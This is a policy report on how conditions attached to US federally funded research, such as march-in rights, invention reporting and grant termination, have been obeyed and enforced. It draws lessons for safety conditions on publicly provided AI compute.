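# How conditions on publicly funded research have been obeyed and enforced, and what that predicts for publicly provided compute

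## What a condition on public research money is, and how it is enforced

Governments that pay for research usually attach conditions to the money. A US university that accepts a federal grant agrees to report the resulting inventions, make the resulting papers free to read, and follow laboratory safety rules. A condition is a duty that someone accepts in return for public money, data or compute. Compute means processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. States have long given scientists time on supercomputers, and some now run programmes specifically for AI, such as the UK's AI Research Resource and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). If a state gives an AI developer compute on conditions, will the developer keep them?

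The conditions could cover testing a model before release, reporting incidents, protecting the model from theft, or publishing results. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that governments explore conditions for users of public compute. Facilities might require users to publish their findings and share their trained models, and might work with regulators to add requirements on safety testing. The report also warned that overly strict conditions could deter valuable research. In 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, sent more detailed advice to the task force designing NAIRR. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) proposed requirements that rise with the compute allocation, the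 amount of compute a programme grants to a user. A small user would describe the project, sign a code of conduct and face spot checks that the compute was being used for the stated purpose. A large user might face outside audits, or "red team" exercises in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Heim and Anderljung scaled the requirements by compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and nobody can easily predict the uses of a capable general model.

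Safety conditions on public compute are still mostly proposals, so this report draws its evidence from seven cases in American research funding: the government's power to force the licensing of inventions, the duty to report those inventions, a drug-pricing clause that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted in 1989 and dropped in 1995, free access to papers, the sharing of genomic data, export-control and security clauses, and safety rules for research on dangerous pathogens. In each case, an agency makes an award (a grant, contract or cooperative agreement) to a recipient, usually a university, company or institute, which is then accountable for meeting the conditions.

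### How a condition binds

The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a federal grant. The statute that authorises the programme comes first, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance together with the terms of the individual award. A condition can be set at any of these levels, and the level largely determines how hard it is to remove. Only Congress can repeal a duty in a statute. An agency can rewrite a regulation, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. It can drop a duty that exists only in the award terms by updating its template.

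Most of the general rules on managing and policing awards are in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the Uniform Guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, writes it. The current version binds an agency's recipients only if the agency adopts it by regulation, as at least 35 agencies have.

The institution, rather than the scientist, usually accepts the conditions on a grant. An official with power to commit the university signs the application, and at NIH, for example, the university accepts the award's terms by drawing the money. Researchers then have to file the invention report or deposit the dataset. They may never have read the terms, so a condition can go unmet without anyone deciding to break it.

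The Constitution also limits these conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about conditions on highway money for the states, the Supreme Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare. The condition must be unambiguous and relate to the federal interest in the programme, and it must not induce unconstitutional conduct or amount to coercion. For a safety condition on compute, clarity looks like the hard requirement to meet. "Follow responsible practices" gives an agency much less to enforce than "send us the test results thirty days before release".

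Whether an agency can add conditions to a grant after awarding it is contested. Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements* describes *County of King v. Turner*, in which the plaintiffs challenged new conditions that the Trump administration had placed on previously awarded homelessness and transport grants.

### Duties before, during and after the benefit

The timing of a duty probably matters as much for enforcement as its content. Some duties must be performed before the recipient gets the benefit. For example, a scientist who wants restricted data must first sign an agreement. If the scientist doesn't sign, the agency withholds the data and has no need to investigate or impose a penalty.

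Other duties come due while the recipient is still receiving money. Agencies pay many multi-year grants one year at a time. The recipient submits a progress report before each continuation award, which is the next year's money, released without a new competition. An official who finds an overdue duty at that point can withhold the money until the recipient performs it.

Some duties come due only after the money has been spent. Patents and papers often appear years after the experiment, sometimes after the last payment. The agency then has nothing left to withhold on that award, so it must try to recover money already spent, go to court, or rely on the recipient wanting another grant. A duty to test an AI model before release would often come late too, because a developer with a finished model has already used most of the compute.

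### The sanctions

*Remedies for noncompliance*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lists the current sanctions for breaking a condition. An agency can begin with "specific conditions", which are extra requirements on the recipient. If it determines that these cannot fix the problem, it may choose one or more heavier remedies. The regulation does not rank those, so the order of severity below is approximate. The last row comes from a separate statute.

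| Sanction | Effect | Who decides | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific conditions | Extra reports, closer monitoring, or payment only after the recipient has spent its own money | Awarding agency | Request to reconsider |
| Withheld payment | Money stops until the recipient corrects the breach | Awarding agency | Objection to the agency |
| Disallowed costs | The recipient bears the cost of the offending activity and repays what it has drawn for it | Awarding agency, often after an audit | Objection; an appeal board at some agencies |
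| Suspension or termination of the award | Funded work stops, for a time or for good | Awarding agency | Objection; appeal where another law grants one; court |
| Refusal of further funding | No new or continuation award for the project or programme | Awarding agency | Objection; appeal where another law grants one |
| Debarment | No new awards from any federal agency, usually for up to three years | The agency's debarring official | Chance to contest the proposal, then court |
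| False Claims Act judgment | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | Federal court | Ordinary appeal |

Recipients have only a limited right to contest sanctions. The eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals* requires an agency that starts a remedy for noncompliance to let the recipient object and submit information. The recipient can get a hearing or a further appeal only where another statute or regulation provides one. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, has a Departmental Appeals Board that hears disputes over disallowed costs and some terminations. Elsewhere, the agency that imposed the sanction may also consider the objection.

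Debarment is a ban on receiving federal awards for a set period. It reaches across the whole government, which makes it severe and also awkward to use. A debarred university would lose new grants for chemists and historians who had nothing to do with the breach. Agencies can debar an individual researcher instead, and that threat is easier to believe. (An agency can also "suspend" a person or institution from new awards while an investigation runs, which is different from suspending one award.)

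The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The Justice Department can sue, and so can an insider, who usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. This gives a laboratory manager or compliance officer a financial reason to report false claims that the agency might not have found.

A recipient that breaks a condition has made a false claim only if it also misrepresented its compliance and the misrepresentation was material, meaning that it would matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated continued payment by officials who knew of a violation as strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that tolerates breaches for years therefore makes it harder to impose the heaviest penalty for them.

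### Ending an award without a breach

All of these sanctions apply only when the recipient has done something wrong. Government contracts have long also allowed termination for convenience, in which an agency ends a contract because doing so is in the government's interest. The contractor need not have breached the contract, and it recovers its costs for completed work plus the reasonable expenses of winding down.

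In the past, agencies generally ended a grant only for noncompliance or with the recipient's agreement, according to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In 2020 OMB added a clause that lets agencies terminate, within the limits of the law, an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". According to the firm, no agency used it until the second Trump administration. That administration has terminated billions of dollars in awards, often by invoking the termination clauses in the grant agreements, the Congressional Research Service reports. Harvard University was among the recipients that lost grants.

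On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to go further. Their *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would let an agency terminate a discretionary award whenever it judged termination to be in the agency's interest, including when the award no longer served the agency's priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". That wording would let an agency fund a project under one set of priorities and then cancel it under another. A district judge hearing *New Jersey v. OMB* had questioned that month whether agencies could do this. Agencies could also order work to stop, generally for up to 90 days. The proposal exempts awards that recipients are entitled to by statute and some others, such as CHIPS Act subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing.

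A recipient terminated this way would get a brief statement of reasons and, in general, its allowable costs up to the termination date, but no administrative hearing unless another law gave it the right to one. The Office of Management and Budget reasoned that hearings exist to establish facts about alleged misconduct, and that a recipient can add little about an agency's priorities. It considered stricter screening and closer monitoring instead, but concluded that neither removed the need to stop a project midway. It also relied heavily on the parallel with contracts.

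That parallel is the weakest part of the case. Greenberg Traurig points out that agencies have inherent authority to buy what they need but can make grants only where a statute authorises them, and that the statute typically fixes the eligible recipients and activities. The firm also notes that a recipient would have to challenge a discretionary termination in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot order the agency to restore the grant. Senate Democrats asked OMB to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeded the office's statutory powers.

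Termination for convenience lets an agency end an award even when the recipient has kept every condition, so this gives recipients more reason to stay in favour with the agency's current leadership than to comply. It also makes the evidence on enforcement less clear, because an agency that suspects a breach could end the award without proving one. Under the proposal, the agency would not have to report a discretionary termination in SAM.gov, the federal award system, as it would a termination for noncompliance. The power could still be useful for safety, since a public compute provider might well want to halt a worrying training run before anyone had established that the developer broke a rule.

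In a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September 2026, Congress barred OMB from issuing the proposed rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December. The law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), which also notes that terminations under existing award terms continue. The National Science Foundation removed the provisions based solely on OMB's proposal from its own draft guidance, but other agencies were still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

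The block may well lapse. Another advocacy page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned before the deadline that none of the proposed funding bills would extend it. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had ended the first weekend of December without a funding deal. Until OMB issues a new rule, the existing Uniform Guidance, last revised in 2024, governs federal awards.

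### Measuring whether a condition works

Four measures make the seven cases comparable, and each can mislead when read alone.

- **Share of recipients complying.** This needs a count of everyone who owed the duty, which agencies often lack. It also matters whether "complying" means filing the form on time, filing it eventually, or doing what the form describes.
- **Breaches detected.** The number depends on how hard anyone looked. An agency that audits nobody will find almost nothing.
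- **Sanctions imposed.** Zero sanctions fits a condition that everyone obeys, and it fits equally well a condition that nobody enforces. What separates the two is whether the agency knew of breaches and let them pass.
- **Effect on behaviour.** Some recipients would have published the paper or secured the laboratory anyway. The best evidence comes from a change in the rule or its enforcement, with behaviour recorded on both sides of it.

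The fourth should matter most to a government designing compute conditions, and is also the hardest to observe. Even a power that no agency has ever used could affect how recipients behave if they believed an agency might use it.

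## March-in rights: a licensing power never used

When a recipient of federal research money patents an invention made with it, march-in rights let the funding agency force the recipient, in certain circumstances, to license the patent to someone else. Congress created this power in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, and no agency has ever used it. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts about a dozen requests to march in, all of which agencies declined.

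The power may have value even though no agency has ever used it. Most march-in requests asked for a cheaper drug or medical technology, which the Act may never have allowed agencies to order, and some patent holders made concessions while an agency was considering a request.

### The bargain of 1980

Before 1980 the government generally kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. Thomas (2016) traces this practice to a 1963 Kennedy administration policy in *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, a report for Congress. The policy let contractors obtain the rights in some circumstances. March-in rights descend from a clause that allowed the government to require those contractors to license the invention when health needs or other public purposes called for it.

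Critics thought that government ownership left inventions unused. Suppose a university chemist finds a promising compound with NIH money. A drug company would have to pay for clinical trials, which are expensive and often fail. Without exclusive rights, it might never start them, because generic manufacturers could copy the drug as soon as the trials succeeded. Congress accepted this argument. The Act lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep title to a "subject invention", meaning one they conceived or first made to work under a federal award. In 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large companies the same way, as far as the law allowed.

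In return, the recipient must report the invention, acknowledge the federal support in the patent and work to get the invention into use. A company that receives an exclusive licence to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to manufacture it substantially there, unless the agency waives this requirement. The government also gets a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. If the owner fails to work towards putting the invention into use or leaves a serious need unmet, march-in rights allow the agency to have it licensed to another producer.

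### The four grounds

An agency can march in only if it finds that at least one of four grounds applies. Thomas points out that the owner's appeal suspends the order on only two of these grounds.

| Ground | What the agency must find | Does an appeal suspend the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical application | The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to use, and probably won't within a reasonable time | Yes, until all appeals end |
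| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need | Not automatically |
| Public use | The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a use that federal regulations require | Yes, until all appeals end |
| US manufacturing | The manufacturing agreement is missing and the agency has not waived it, or an exclusive licensee has broken it | Not automatically |

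Most of the legal argument concerns the definition of "practical application". An invention has reached practical application when somebody makes or uses it and its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". If price is one of the terms, a drug that few people can afford might not qualify, even if every pharmacy stocks it.

A march-in order leaves the patent in force, so the owner can still sue anyone else who infringes it. The new licensee gets only permission to use the invention, presumably in return for a royalty. It still needs a factory and, for a drug, approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

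### From notice to appeal

Anyone may ask an agency to march in, and an agency can also act on its own initiative. The steps are as follows.

1. The agency writes to the recipient, describes the problem and asks for informal talks. The recipient has 30 days to respond. After the talks, the agency has 120 days to open formal proceedings or drop the matter, according to Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's guide.
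2. If the agency goes ahead, it sends a formal notice setting out its grounds. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the recipient 30 days to oppose.
3. If the recipient raises a genuine dispute about important facts, an official investigates them. The recipient can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses.
4. Both sides then have 30 days to submit written arguments, under the current rules in the eCFR, and can ask for an oral hearing.
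5. The head of the agency, or a delegate, decides. Even where one of the four grounds applies, the decision-maker has to consider the Act's wider aims, such as getting inventions to market.
6. The recipient, the inventor or an exclusive licensee can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims within sixty days of the decision, under the statutory text reproduced in BlueIron IP's *35 U.S.C. § 203 March-in rights*.

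The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, explains in its *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023) that march-in proceedings are confidential and closed to the public. The funding agency can abandon a proceeding at any point.

This procedure strongly protects the patent owner. The fixed periods in the first four steps can total seven months, not counting fact-finding, the decision and the appeal. A patient group that asked for the order has no comparable rights and is not among those the statute allows to appeal. A complaint about price also rests most naturally on "reasonable terms", which is part of the practical application ground, and an appeal would suspend an order made on that ground. The patent keeps running in the meantime, and nobody needs a licence once it expires, so even an owner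 that expects to lose can gain a good deal from delay.

### Four disputes

The first well-known request came from CellPro, which sold the Ceprate system for processing bone marrow. A court found that the system infringed patents belonging to Johns Hopkins University. In March 1997 CellPro asked NIH to march in on those patents, and former senator Birch Bayh, co-author of the Act, was among those who signed the request. CellPro argued largely from health need, since Ceprate was the only product of its kind with FDA approval. NIH refused that August because Hopkins and its licensees had not sought an immediate halt to CellPro's sales and were making reasonable efforts to bring their own device to market. It also said it was wary of "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single company", because investors might then avoid federally funded medical technology.

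Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) reports in *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights* that NIH did not allow Hopkins to enforce an injunction against Ceprate until the FDA had approved the competing device. CellPro later went bankrupt, and Ceprate, which some oncologists preferred, disappeared. KEI blames NIH's refusal to march in, but it has a stake in how people read this history because it campaigns for cheaper medicines and has itself asked agencies to march in.

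In December 2003 Abbott Laboratories raised the price of Norvir, its stand-alone version of the HIV drug ritonavir, by 400 percent. The following month a group called Essential Inventions responded by asking NIH to license generic manufacturers, which would pay Abbott a 5 percent royalty and contribute to a research fund. NIH held a public hearing, the only one in any march-in case according to KEI. Bayh testified there too, this time in support of Abbott, a client of the law firm where he then worked.

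NIH refused in July 2004. It found that Abbott had made the drug sufficiently available. It called march-in an "extraordinary remedy" that was not an appropriate way to control prices, and left drug pricing to Congress. By then Abbott had offered to reverse the increase for federal programmes, which KEI says covered roughly 70 percent of patients taking HIV drugs. NIH gave much the same answer that September about Xalatan, a glaucoma drug that Pfizer sold in the United States at two to five times its price in other rich countries. In 2012 NIH received a second Norvir petition, a request to march in when American prices exceeded those in other high-income countries. NIH replied that a price gap met none of the four grounds for march-in.

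In 2010, three petitioners affected by a shortage of Fabrazyme asked the government to license other manufacturers on grounds of health need. Genzyme, the only company with an approved treatment for Fabry disease in the United States, could not make enough of the drug and was rationing it. On its face this was the best case anyone had brought, because patients were going without treatment. KEI reports that several fell ill and one died. NIH still refused because, according to Thomas, Genzyme was working diligently to fix its production problems and no other company was likely to win FDA approval before Genzyme fixed them. NIH kept monitoring the shortage and, according to KEI, forced the patent's owner, the medical school at Mount Sinai in New York, to stop seeking an injunction against a competing treatment that Shire sold in Europe.

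The dispute over the price of Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, lasted seven years. Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, invented the drug with money from NIH and the US Army, and Astellas and Pfizer sell it in the United States. According to GAO, it could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. In January 2016 KEI and a patients' group asked NIH and the Defense Department to allow generic production, arguing that the price was not a reasonable term. A manufacturer, Biolyse Pharma, offered to supply federal programmes at $3 a pill, about 95 percent below what Medicare was paying. NIH refused the request in June because sales were rising and it saw no evidence of a shortage. The petitioners appealed to the health secretary in 2017, but Francis Collins, the NIH director who had made the original decision, rejected the appeal.

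Patients then petitioned the Army in 2019 and the health department in 2021. NIH answered the second petition in March 2023. Goodwin's *NIH Again Refuses to Exercise March-In Rights to Control Drug Price* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that NIH considered the drug widely available, citing Astellas's estimate that more than 200,000 patients had been treated with it since 2012. NIH also said the march-in procedure would take too long, given the remaining patent life, to lower the cost effectively. That was a fair description of the procedure, but the government had spent seven years of the patent's life turning down requests, including sixteen months on this one.

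### Did the threat change anything?

No agency has ever used its march-in rights, so they can have affected behaviour only if some patent holder acted differently because it feared an order. The cases above include several possible examples, some more convincing than others.

In CellPro, taking the only approved device away from patients would have strengthened CellPro's claim of an unmet health need, so the patent holders had a reason to hold back. NIH then cited their restraint as a reason not to march in. The threat of march-in is therefore a plausible cause of the delay. But courts also weigh harm to the public before they order a product off the market, so Hopkins might have had to wait anyway. The benefit also lasted only until the rival device won approval.

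Norvir is the only case in KEI's list with a price cut. Abbott offered the cut while NIH was considering the march-in petition, so the petition may have prompted it. But Abbott was also under other pressure. Members of Congress had joined the petitioners, the price increase was notorious, and NIH was taking public testimony about it. Abbott also limited the cut to federal programmes, where Congress could have hurt it most. Comparing Abbott with companies that imposed similar increases on drugs with no federally funded patents could help separate these causes, by showing whether those companies backed down as often. No such comparison supports the claim that the petition caused the cut. The episode does show that a march-in petition can give a political campaign a forum and a deadline, which may be useful even if nobody expects an order.

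Ouellette and Sampat (2024), in *The Feasibility of Using Bayh-Dole March-In Rights to Lower Drug Prices*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), state that agencies have obtained voluntary price reductions by threatening march-in. Their only citation for this is KEI, so the evidence still comes from a single advocate.

The evidence on Fabrazyme is even weaker. KEI credits NIH with ending Mount Sinai's attempt to block Shire's product in Europe, but it also reports that Shire had brought a case for a compulsory licence in Germany and resolved it by obtaining a licence from Mount Sinai. The German case alone could explain the outcome.

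The threat of march-in may have had more influence in some less famous cases, where a government body was investigating or wanted something specific for itself. In 2001, KEI reports, the health department used march-in as leverage to secure an open licence on stem-cell patents held by a foundation at the University of Wisconsin. In 2006, the Centers for Disease Control threatened to march in on patents that manufacturers needed for avian flu vaccines. In a dispute that began in 1999, Ventana Medical Systems asked the Department of Energy for access to a University of California patent on a method of staining chromosomes. The department spent 30 months establishing the facts, after which the parties settled and Ventana got its licence. Companies often settle patent disputes, so the investigation may not have been decisive, but it would have given the university a reason to negotiate.

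NIST partly supported this in 2023, when it wrote that several agencies had considered march-in and then either declined to use it or found another solution with the parties, but it named no cases. The public record of these talks is so thin that in 2016 Thomas could find no march-in petition to any agency except NIH, though GAO has since confirmed that the Departments of Defense and Energy also received them. If an agency gets what it wants through confidential talks, the case may never be counted as a success for march-in rights, and the same secrecy makes any claimed success hard to check.

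There is also a selection problem. The Act was mainly meant to stop owners from leaving inventions unused, and hardly any of the well-known requests alleged that. University officials told GAO that their licences set deadlines for development and sales, that they rarely have to remind companies of these, and that they terminate the licence when a company fails to meet them. The threat of march-in may work so well that agencies never need to carry it out, but universities would probably police their licensees anyway, since they earn little from a product that nobody sells. Several of the people GAO interviewed valued the power as leverage for commercialisation, but nobody has measured its effect.

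The threat of march-in probably has less influence on drug prices than it once did. Abbott made its concession before NIH had publicly ruled out using march-in to control prices. By 2016, Astellas could see that NIH had repeatedly refused to use the power, and none of the accounts of the Xtandi dispute mentions a price cut in response to the petitions. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but a company would plausibly worry less about a power that an agency has declined to use several times. Recipients of public compute would likewise worry less about a severe sanction if the government turned down the first few plausible requests to apply it.

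### Why agencies refused

The simplest explanation is that price was never a lawful ground for march-in. In 2002 Bayh and his co-sponsor Robert Dole wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Act "makes no reference to a reasonable price" dictated by the government, and that march-in was for inventions that companies had failed to commercialise. On this view, a drug on general sale has reached practical application whatever it costs. NIH has decided every petition about price on this basis.

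Bayh and Dole were answering two academics, Peter Arno and Michael Davis, who had argued that Congress put a price control into the Act and that agencies failed to enforce it. The Act's wording supports their argument somewhat, since price is ordinarily among the terms of a sale. But a Congress that meant to control prices would probably have explained how to tell a reasonable price from an unreasonable one. The sponsors' testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because they gave it more than twenty years after the vote.

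Officials have also treated it as an open question whether agencies can march in over price alone. In 2016 the health secretary, Sylvia Burwell, told members of Congress that the criteria were clear enough without further guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) reports that in 2019 NIST found that uncertainty about march-in and prices was harming the market. In January 2021 NIST proposed a rule that would have prevented agencies from marching in on the basis of price alone. It would have had little reason to do so if the Act already plainly excluded price. The proposal drew more than 81,000 comments, many of them hostile, and the Biden administration dropped the provision in 2023.

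The other explanation is that agencies were avoiding a burdensome and untested power. This fits CellPro and Fabrazyme better, because neither petition depended on price and NIH refused both. To march in, an agency would have to establish the facts in a proceeding much like a trial, then probably defend its decision before judges who have never interpreted this part of the Act. Its opponent might be a university that it funds and works with every week. Patients and insurers would benefit if the order succeeded, but the agency would take the blame if it failed or if investors turned away from federally funded inventions. NIH's decisions in 1997 and 2023 cite investors' reactions and the length of the procedure as concerns.

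Both explanations are probably partly right. NIH's legal position explains why it refused the petitions about price, and caution may explain why it never looked for a case that would test that position. In the Fabrazyme case, NIH also had a good practical reason to refuse, because a licence would not have got a second product through the FDA in time. The legal doubt makes a test case risky, so no agency has brought one, and the doubt persists.

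### How few drugs an order could reach

Even if an agency marched in over price and won in court, it could open very few drugs to competition. A drug usually has several patents, and march-in applies only to those that came from a federal award to an outside recipient. If the manufacturer holds a privately funded patent on, say, the formulation, a generic company needs permission to use that too.

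Ouellette and Sampat (2024), in *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices*, measured how many drugs have patents open to march-in. They searched patent texts, later corrections, NIH's database and government registers for federal support behind each patent on the 883 patented drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2022. At least one patent was open to march-in for 68 of the drugs (8 percent), and every patent was for 18 (2 percent). March-in alone could have removed the patent barriers for 14 of the 1,213 drug products with unexpired patents in October 2023.

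Waiting for the private patents to expire would seldom help, because they usually outlast the federally funded ones. Among the 50 drugs with both kinds of patent, the federally funded one expired last in only six. Generic companies could challenge the private patents in court, and Ouellette and Sampat calculate that if every challenge succeeded, the number of products within reach of march-in in October 2023 would rise from 14 to 41. Xtandi is an excellent test case but unrepresentative, because it is one of the few drugs whose patents are all eligible for march-in.

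The study covers small-molecule drugs but not biologics, such as antibodies, which account for a disproportionate share of expensive medicines. Public data on biologics patents are poor. Biologics tend to have even more patents per drug, so Ouellette and Sampat expect march-in rights to cover a smaller share of biologics. Some recipients also fail to disclose federal funding, which would make the true number of eligible patents higher than the study's count.

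In their working paper, Ouellette and Sampat suspect that march-in would also have little reach in chips and electronics, because those products typically contain more patented inventions than a drug does. Similarly, if a developer trains a model mostly on its own machines and runs one stage on the state's, a condition that covers only that stage may give the state little control over the finished model.

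### The draft guidance of 2023

On the day NIH turned down the last Xtandi petition, the health and commerce departments announced a review of march-in authority. The review led to draft guidance, which NIST published that December after a year of work with other agencies. The draft asked agencies to decide whether the Act covers the invention, whether one of the four grounds applies, and whether marching in would serve the Act's aims. It treated price as a legitimate factor under two of the grounds, reversing the emphasis of the 2021 proposal. Under the practical application ground, an agency could consider whether an unreasonable price was limiting the public's access. Under the health or safety ground, it could consider whether the owner was exploiting a need by charging an "extreme and unjustified" price, for example through a sudden increase after a disaster.

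The draft guidance does not define an unreasonable price. It gives eight hypothetical cases, and GAO noted that price comes up in only two of them, about water purification and respiratory masks in an emergency. None of the three drug examples discusses price, although most of the argument was about drug prices. The guidance would not bind agencies even in final form.

By February 2024, when the consultation closed, the public had submitted 51,762 comments for or against the draft, and 91 percent were in favour. That share reflects organised campaigns more than public opinion. GAO found that 98 percent of the comments were copies of nine templates, and a single template in favour of the draft accounted for 42,587 of them. Among the 1,022 comments that people had written themselves, 656 (64 percent) supported the draft and 366 opposed it.

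All 52 comments from universities opposed the guidance. Universities are the recipients in most of these disputes and would be directly affected by it. They warned that companies would avoid licensing federally funded inventions if an agency could intervene over price later, and that start-ups dependent on venture capital would suffer most. In 16 of the comments, they said drug prices might rise as a result. Universities also had a direct interest because their licensing offices would lose revenue, which they acknowledged in 32 of the comments.

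Nobody knows how much investment a price-based march-in power would deter. Ouellette and Sampat say commercialisation could fall by 1 percent, by 50 percent or not at all, and that we can't tell which because agencies have never varied the policy in a way that would show it. The closest precedent is a pricing clause that NIH used for a few years from 1989, but it applied to a different kind of agreement.

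NIST revised the draft in 2024, but as of December 2025 it had not finished the guidance and had no timeline for doing so. NIST officials told GAO that agencies and outside groups had not reached enough consensus, and that the change of administration in January 2025 meant reconsidering the next steps. Some officials at the agencies that helped write the draft had opposed including price at all. In 2025, the new administration also threatened to use march-in rights in a letter to Harvard about its patents.

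## Invention reporting duties and the review of Harvard's patents

The Commerce Department's letter to Harvard covered both march-in rights and the more routine duties that come with keeping title to a subject invention. A university that fails to report such an invention to the funding agency can lose the patent. This is a heavier penalty than march-in, which leaves the patent with its owner. At least one agency has taken title from an owner for failing to report, and won in court.

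### What the owner must do

Agencies put a standard clause into nearly all their research funding agreements, and the eCFR's *Standard patent rights clauses* gives the current wording. A university must have written agreements requiring its research staff to report inventions promptly to whoever handles its patents. Once an inventor reports an invention in writing, the university has two months to send the agency a report with enough technical detail to explain it. The university then has two years to decide whether to keep title and another year to apply for a patent. Publication can shorten both periods, because US law allows only a year after an invention becomes public to apply for a patent.

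| Duty | Deadline | What the owner risks under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the invention to the agency | Two months after the inventor reports it in writing to the patent staff | Title, and the free licence that an owner who gives up title usually keeps |
| Elect to keep title | Two years after disclosure, or sooner after publication | Title |
| File a first patent application | One year after election, or sooner after publication | Title in any country where the owner missed the deadline, unless it files before the agency asks for title |
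| Acknowledge federal support | In the patent application and the patent | No specific penalty |
| Report on use | When the agency asks, at most once a year | No specific penalty |
| Get exclusive US licensees to agree to manufacture substantially in the United States | Before granting the licence | March-in |

The first deadline runs from the inventor's written report, so it never starts if the scientist doesn't contact the patent staff.

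It can also be hard to tell whether an invention is a subject invention, especially when public and private money support related work. Under the regulations that NIST (2023) revised, a university can't escape the duties by adding private money to a federal project. But an invention from a separate, privately funded project is exempt, even if the two projects are closely related or the inventor used an instrument bought with federal money.

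The regulations also exclude arrangements that only let outsiders use government-owned research facilities. A developer that trained a model on a government supercomputer would therefore probably have none of these duties, unless it also held a federal research award or the facility's terms imposed similar duties.

### iEdison

Many agencies receive invention reports through iEdison, a web system run by NIST. NIST acknowledged in 2018 that it could not compel other agencies to use it. According to GAO, a July 2023 executive order directed certain agencies to take steps to move to iEdison by the end of 2025. A GAO review from April 2026 covered about 50,000 invention disclosures to 30 agencies, according to *The Law That Lets Universities Own Federally Funded Inventions*, an online summary.

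A count of disclosures can't show how many inventions owners failed to disclose. Outside researchers have had no direct access to iEdison, and agencies promise not to release reports on an invention's use without the owner's permission. Since 2023 agencies have had to send the Commerce Department annual figures on inventions reported, titles transferred to the government and manufacturing waivers granted, but this reporting is internal to the government. Most of the outside evidence on compliance concerns the duty to acknowledge federal support in patents, because anyone can read a patent.

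### How many owners complied

The early audits were discouraging. In June 1994 the health department's inspector general reported that the Scripps Research Institute in California had under-reported the federal funding behind its inventions. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the report within a month, according to KEI's *Bayh-Dole Obligations to Disclose Federal Funding* (2018).

In 1999 GAO examined 633 medical patents belonging to 12 academic institutions. It found that 143 of them, or 23 percent, had most likely come from NIH-funded work, but their owners had neither reported them in iEdison nor marked them as federally supported. The failure rate among federally funded patents must have been higher than 23 percent, because the 633 presumably included some without federal funding. In 2003 GAO checked whether agencies had improved their procedures, but not whether owners had begun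 to comply.

In 2012 Arti Rai, a law professor, and Bhaven Sampat, an economist, published a larger study of academic biomedical patents issued between 1980 and 2007. They found that 43 percent acknowledged federal support. Over the same period the government paid for about 60 percent of academic research in the life sciences. Rai and Sampat took the gap as initial evidence of under-reporting, but it is fairly weak, since privately funded projects may produce more patents per dollar.

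Their second, better test used NIH's published list of patents that its grant recipients have reported to it. Every patent on that list should acknowledge federal support, but in most years only 60 to 80 percent did, and the share was still below 90 percent in 2007. The owners had already told NIH about these patents and had little to gain by leaving out the acknowledgement, so carelessness seems a likelier explanation than concealment.

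Rai and Sampat also examined drugs, where an omission could matter most. Of 48 drugs with academic patents, 21 had no academic patent that acknowledged federal money. They then compared the inventors' grants and papers with the patents and set aside unclear cases. They found substantial questions about whether the owners of 15 patents, covering eight drugs, should have reported federal support.

Some of the apparent omissions were corrected later. Durvasula, Ouellette and Williams (2021), in *Private and Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, searched scanned correction certificates, which standard patent databases leave out, for 5,187 drug patents. They also counted a patent as acknowledging public funding if it continued an earlier "parent" application that did. Sixteen patents on NIH's list appeared to lack an acknowledgement, but all sixteen had one in a correction, a parent patent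 or both. Durvasula and colleagues concluded that under-reporting may be less of a problem than earlier studies suggested, though their check would miss any patent whose owner neither reported it to NIH nor acknowledged the funding.

On average, owners who added the missing acknowledgement did so 77 months after the patent issued, compared with 46 months for other kinds of correction. KEI publicised a case involving a Novartis drug in which the delay was 18 years. Durvasula and colleagues did not test whether owners delayed deliberately. Even an innocent delay of six years defeats much of the acknowledgement's purpose, because a patient group that read the patent in the meantime would not learn that it could ask for march-in.

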